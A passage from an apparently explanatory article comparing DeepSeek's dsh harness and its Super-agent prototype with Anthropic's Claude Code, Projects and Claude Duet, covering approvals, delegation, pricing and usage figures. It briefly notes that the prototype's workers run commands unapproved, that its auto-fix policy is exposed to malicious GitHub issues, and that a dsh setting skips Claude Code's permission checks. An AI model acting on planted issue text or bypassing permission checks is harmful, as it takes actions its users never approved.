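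Some of these features are unfinished too. Anthropic labels agent view a research preview, and its *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* says that agent teams are experimental and off by default, and that they have known problems with resuming sessions and shutting down. Team members also edit the same copy of the code unless someone assigns each member different files.

The closest match to DeepSeek's router and workers is a newer feature called Projects. A user gives Claude a stream of related tasks in one conversation, and Claude runs them as parallel cloud sessions that share repositories, instructions and memory. The user still has to bring the tasks to that conversation, while DeepSeek's router collects them from GitHub and team chats.

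### The two compared by task

| Question | Public prototype | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start work? | An allowed user, or the agent under a written rule in auto mode | A user, or a schedule, program or GitHub event that a user has set up |
| Where do requests arrive? | GitHub and Feishu | Terminal, code editors, desktop and phone apps, browser, GitHub, GitLab and Slack |
| Who coordinates several agents? | The router | The user, a lead session, a script or a Projects conversation |
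| Who approves commands? | Nobody, since workers run them without asking | The user, unless a permission rule or auto mode allows them |
| Which models can it use? | Those that dsh supports, including DeepSeek, Claude, GPT, Kimi and GLM | Claude only |
| Licence | MIT | Proprietary |
| Support | Bug reports on GitHub, with no promise of a reply | A commercial product with some features in preview |
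| Price | Free software, plus model use and a machine that stays on | A subscription or payment by use |

Many teams will choose an agent based on the second row alone. A team that works in Slack can connect Claude Code without writing any software, and a team that works in Feishu can do the same with the prototype.

Claude Code and dsh-superagent differ less in initiative than the press coverage suggests. A team could have GitHub start Claude Code whenever somebody opens an issue, and forward a group chat into a session through channels. With a suitable instruction, this setup would match much of DeepSeek's "silently reproduce and fix" policy, including its exposure to malicious issues.

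The team would have to build its own software around the policy, whereas the prototype already has the two-stage filter, the panel with its recorded reasons, and the observing mode. These are the prototype's most distinctive features, and a team that prefers another agent can still copy and use them under the MIT licence.

A developer sitting at Claude Code can also refuse a command before it runs, which the prototype doesn't offer. But nobody is there to do so when a scheduled task runs at night, so unattended work in both systems depends on limited permissions and review before merging. A Claude Code session in the cloud runs separately from the developer's own files, but it requires sending the team's code to Anthropic's machines.

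Price is hard to compare without knowing the workload. Running several sessions multiplies token use in either system. Amplifying puts the entry price of dsh at zero plus model use, so the prototype's bill depends on the chosen provider and, with DeepSeek's own service, on the time of day. *DeepSeek Harness Review* (Fidanov, 2026) lists V4-Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens in peak hours and half that at other times, under rates that took effect on 16 August. The peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, which cover most of the working day in Beijing. A team in New York would pay the lower rate throughout normal working hours.

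### A rival that can call Claude Code

"Rival" is a fairly good description of dsh, because a developer can use it instead of Claude Code for the same kind of work. TechNode instead compared dsh with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which makes sense because dsh also handles documents and spreadsheets.

But dsh can also delegate tasks to competing agents. Fidanov found two plugins in its repository, one for Claude Code and one for Codex, that let a dsh session give either agent a task and collect the result. Hightower (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness Launches, DeepSeek Harness vs. Grok Build*, also reports that dsh runs both as subagents. A third plugin does this for any agent that supports the Agent Client Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other programs.

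The Claude Code plugin includes its own copy of Claude Code, and the user logs in with an existing Anthropic account. dsh then sends a written task and the location of the project folder. Claude Code uses the user's normal settings, except that dsh sets how much it may do without permission and can restrict it to planning. A cheap model could do the routine work in dsh, get a plan from Claude Code for restructuring a difficult part of the program, and then carry out the plan itself.

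When dsh delegates a task to Claude Code, Claude Code receives none of the earlier conversation. If dsh has spent an hour tracing a fault to a database, it has to include that finding in the task, or the user may pay for Claude Code to trace the fault again. Delegating a small job can therefore cost more than finishing it in the original session.

Anthropic still earns money from every task that dsh passes to Claude Code, so use of dsh can grow without reducing use of Claude Code. But Claude Code could lose its role as the place where developers start work and decide which model gets each job. Claude Code is less flexible about delegating to other agents, because all its workers are Claude sessions and a different agent can take part only as an outside tool.

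The prototype is a much weaker rival. It serves one repository and takes requests from a team, so its counterparts are Claude Code's GitHub and Slack connections and Projects, rather than the program a developer uses all day. Because the prototype runs on dsh, its workers might be able to delegate to Claude Code. Neither 雷峰网 nor AI信息Gap tested this delegation, which would add another handover after those from developer to router and from router to worker. For a team that tries it, the planning option is the safer place to start, since another setting skips Claude Code's permission checks entirely.

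### Claude Duet and other personal agents

字母榜 compares the Super-agent with Claude Duet, Anthropic's email and calendar assistant, which also acts without a prompt but serves one person. Duet sends a briefing each morning, looks for new developments every few hours, and contacts the user if it finds something important. It can draft a reply or prepare a task on its own, but it needs approval before sending, paying, signing or deleting.

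The two companies limit their agents' initiative at different points. Duet may look into almost anything in the user's account, but has to stop before a step that affects other people or is hard to undo. The prototype can start work only because of a request or a written rule. After that, a worker can run commands, post comments and open a pull request, and a person normally decides only on the merge.

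That difference suits the two kinds of work reasonably well. A reviewer can close an unwanted pull request in a few minutes, but the user can't take back an unwanted email to a customer. A team that gives a coding agent access to email or a live database also needs a rule like Duet's, because the agent can then act outside the pull request.

字母榜 explains that Duet checks only every few hours so that background work doesn't quickly use up the user's subscription allowance. The prototype can check GitHub every minute because an ordinary program does the checking. If it took three hours to notice a bug report, a developer would often have already started on it.

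A morning briefing also fits poorly with DeepSeek's principle of taking as little attention as possible. It takes a few minutes to read every day, even when nothing has happened. That may be worthwhile for one person's email, since the user would otherwise have to open the inbox. In a group chat, every member would have to take the time to read it.

Other companies had tried personal briefings earlier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 to do research overnight and present the results in the morning. Google followed that December with CC, an experimental agent that emails users an overview of their day.

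### What 1.54 million daily users means

DeepSeek's usage figures make dsh look like an established competitor. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million*, daily users rose from 271,000 in the week to 30 September to 429,000 a week later and 1.54 million in the week to 4 November. The desktop app, released on 29 September, probably helped.

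The technology site 钛媒体 gives the same numbers but reports that the last one covers only 4 November, a Wednesday, while the September figure is a seven-day average. If people used dsh equally on working days and never at weekends, Wednesday's usage would be 1.4 times the weekly average, so the comparable November average would be 1.1 million. Growth since September would then be about fourfold instead of nearly sixfold.

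The count includes only people who use DeepSeek's official API, the service through which programs call its models, so it leaves out anyone who runs dsh with another provider's models. It also includes people who use dsh to write documents or read research papers. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026) reports that about 60% of active users have made or installed at least one third-party plugin. Many have therefore at least tried to adapt the program to their own work.

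These users consume about 92 trillion tokens a day. *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (Zhang, 2026) puts the average at roughly 60 million per user. Most of that is probably repeated context, since nobody reads or writes that much, and 60 million cached tokens would cost only about 1.2 yuan at the V4.1-Flash price AI信息Gap paid. A few people running agents all day could also raise the average well above typical use.

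None of this measures use of the Super-agent prototype, and DeepSeek has published no usage figures for it. The effect of dsh on public code is also unknown, because dsh works under the developer's own identity and Amplifying has found no way to tell which changes on GitHub it made.

### Which team should choose which

No shared benchmark compares the prototype with Claude Code. Fidanov calls Claude Code the better coding agent "in absolute terms", but gives no measurements and works for DeepInfra, which sells access to the models dsh can use. In the article's only test, dsh built a tool to turn dictation into notes. The first version took 6 minutes and 23 seconds and cost three cents, but installing it broke dictation in every other app. A second round fixed this for seven cents.

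A team can compare the two systems itself by giving both the same set of past bugs. If both run the same Claude model, any difference in results comes mostly from the software around the model. To learn which package is better value, the team can run each system with the model it would pay for. Ordinary coding benchmarks can't replace this test because they give the agent one clear task at a time, without the chat in which it would have to find that task.

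Until somebody publishes such a test, practical needs are the best guide:

- **A team on GitHub and Slack that wants a maintained product** should start with Claude Code, first for requested fixes and reviews, and add scheduled tasks later.
- **A team that wants to choose its model, or run one on its own servers,** is better off with dsh. It should stay on a fixed version and test each update, because plugin settings can change between releases.
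- **A team that uses Feishu and has an unimportant repository and a developer with time to read source code** can learn a lot from the prototype. It shouldn't depend on it for urgent bugs.
- **A company that builds its own agents** may get most from the prototype's code and the design article, even if it never runs the system.
- **One person who wants help with email and appointments** needs an agent like Duet, since the prototype handles neither.

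In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, including their subsidiaries abroad, from using its services. A team at one of these companies would need to check whether it can use Claude Code, including through dsh.
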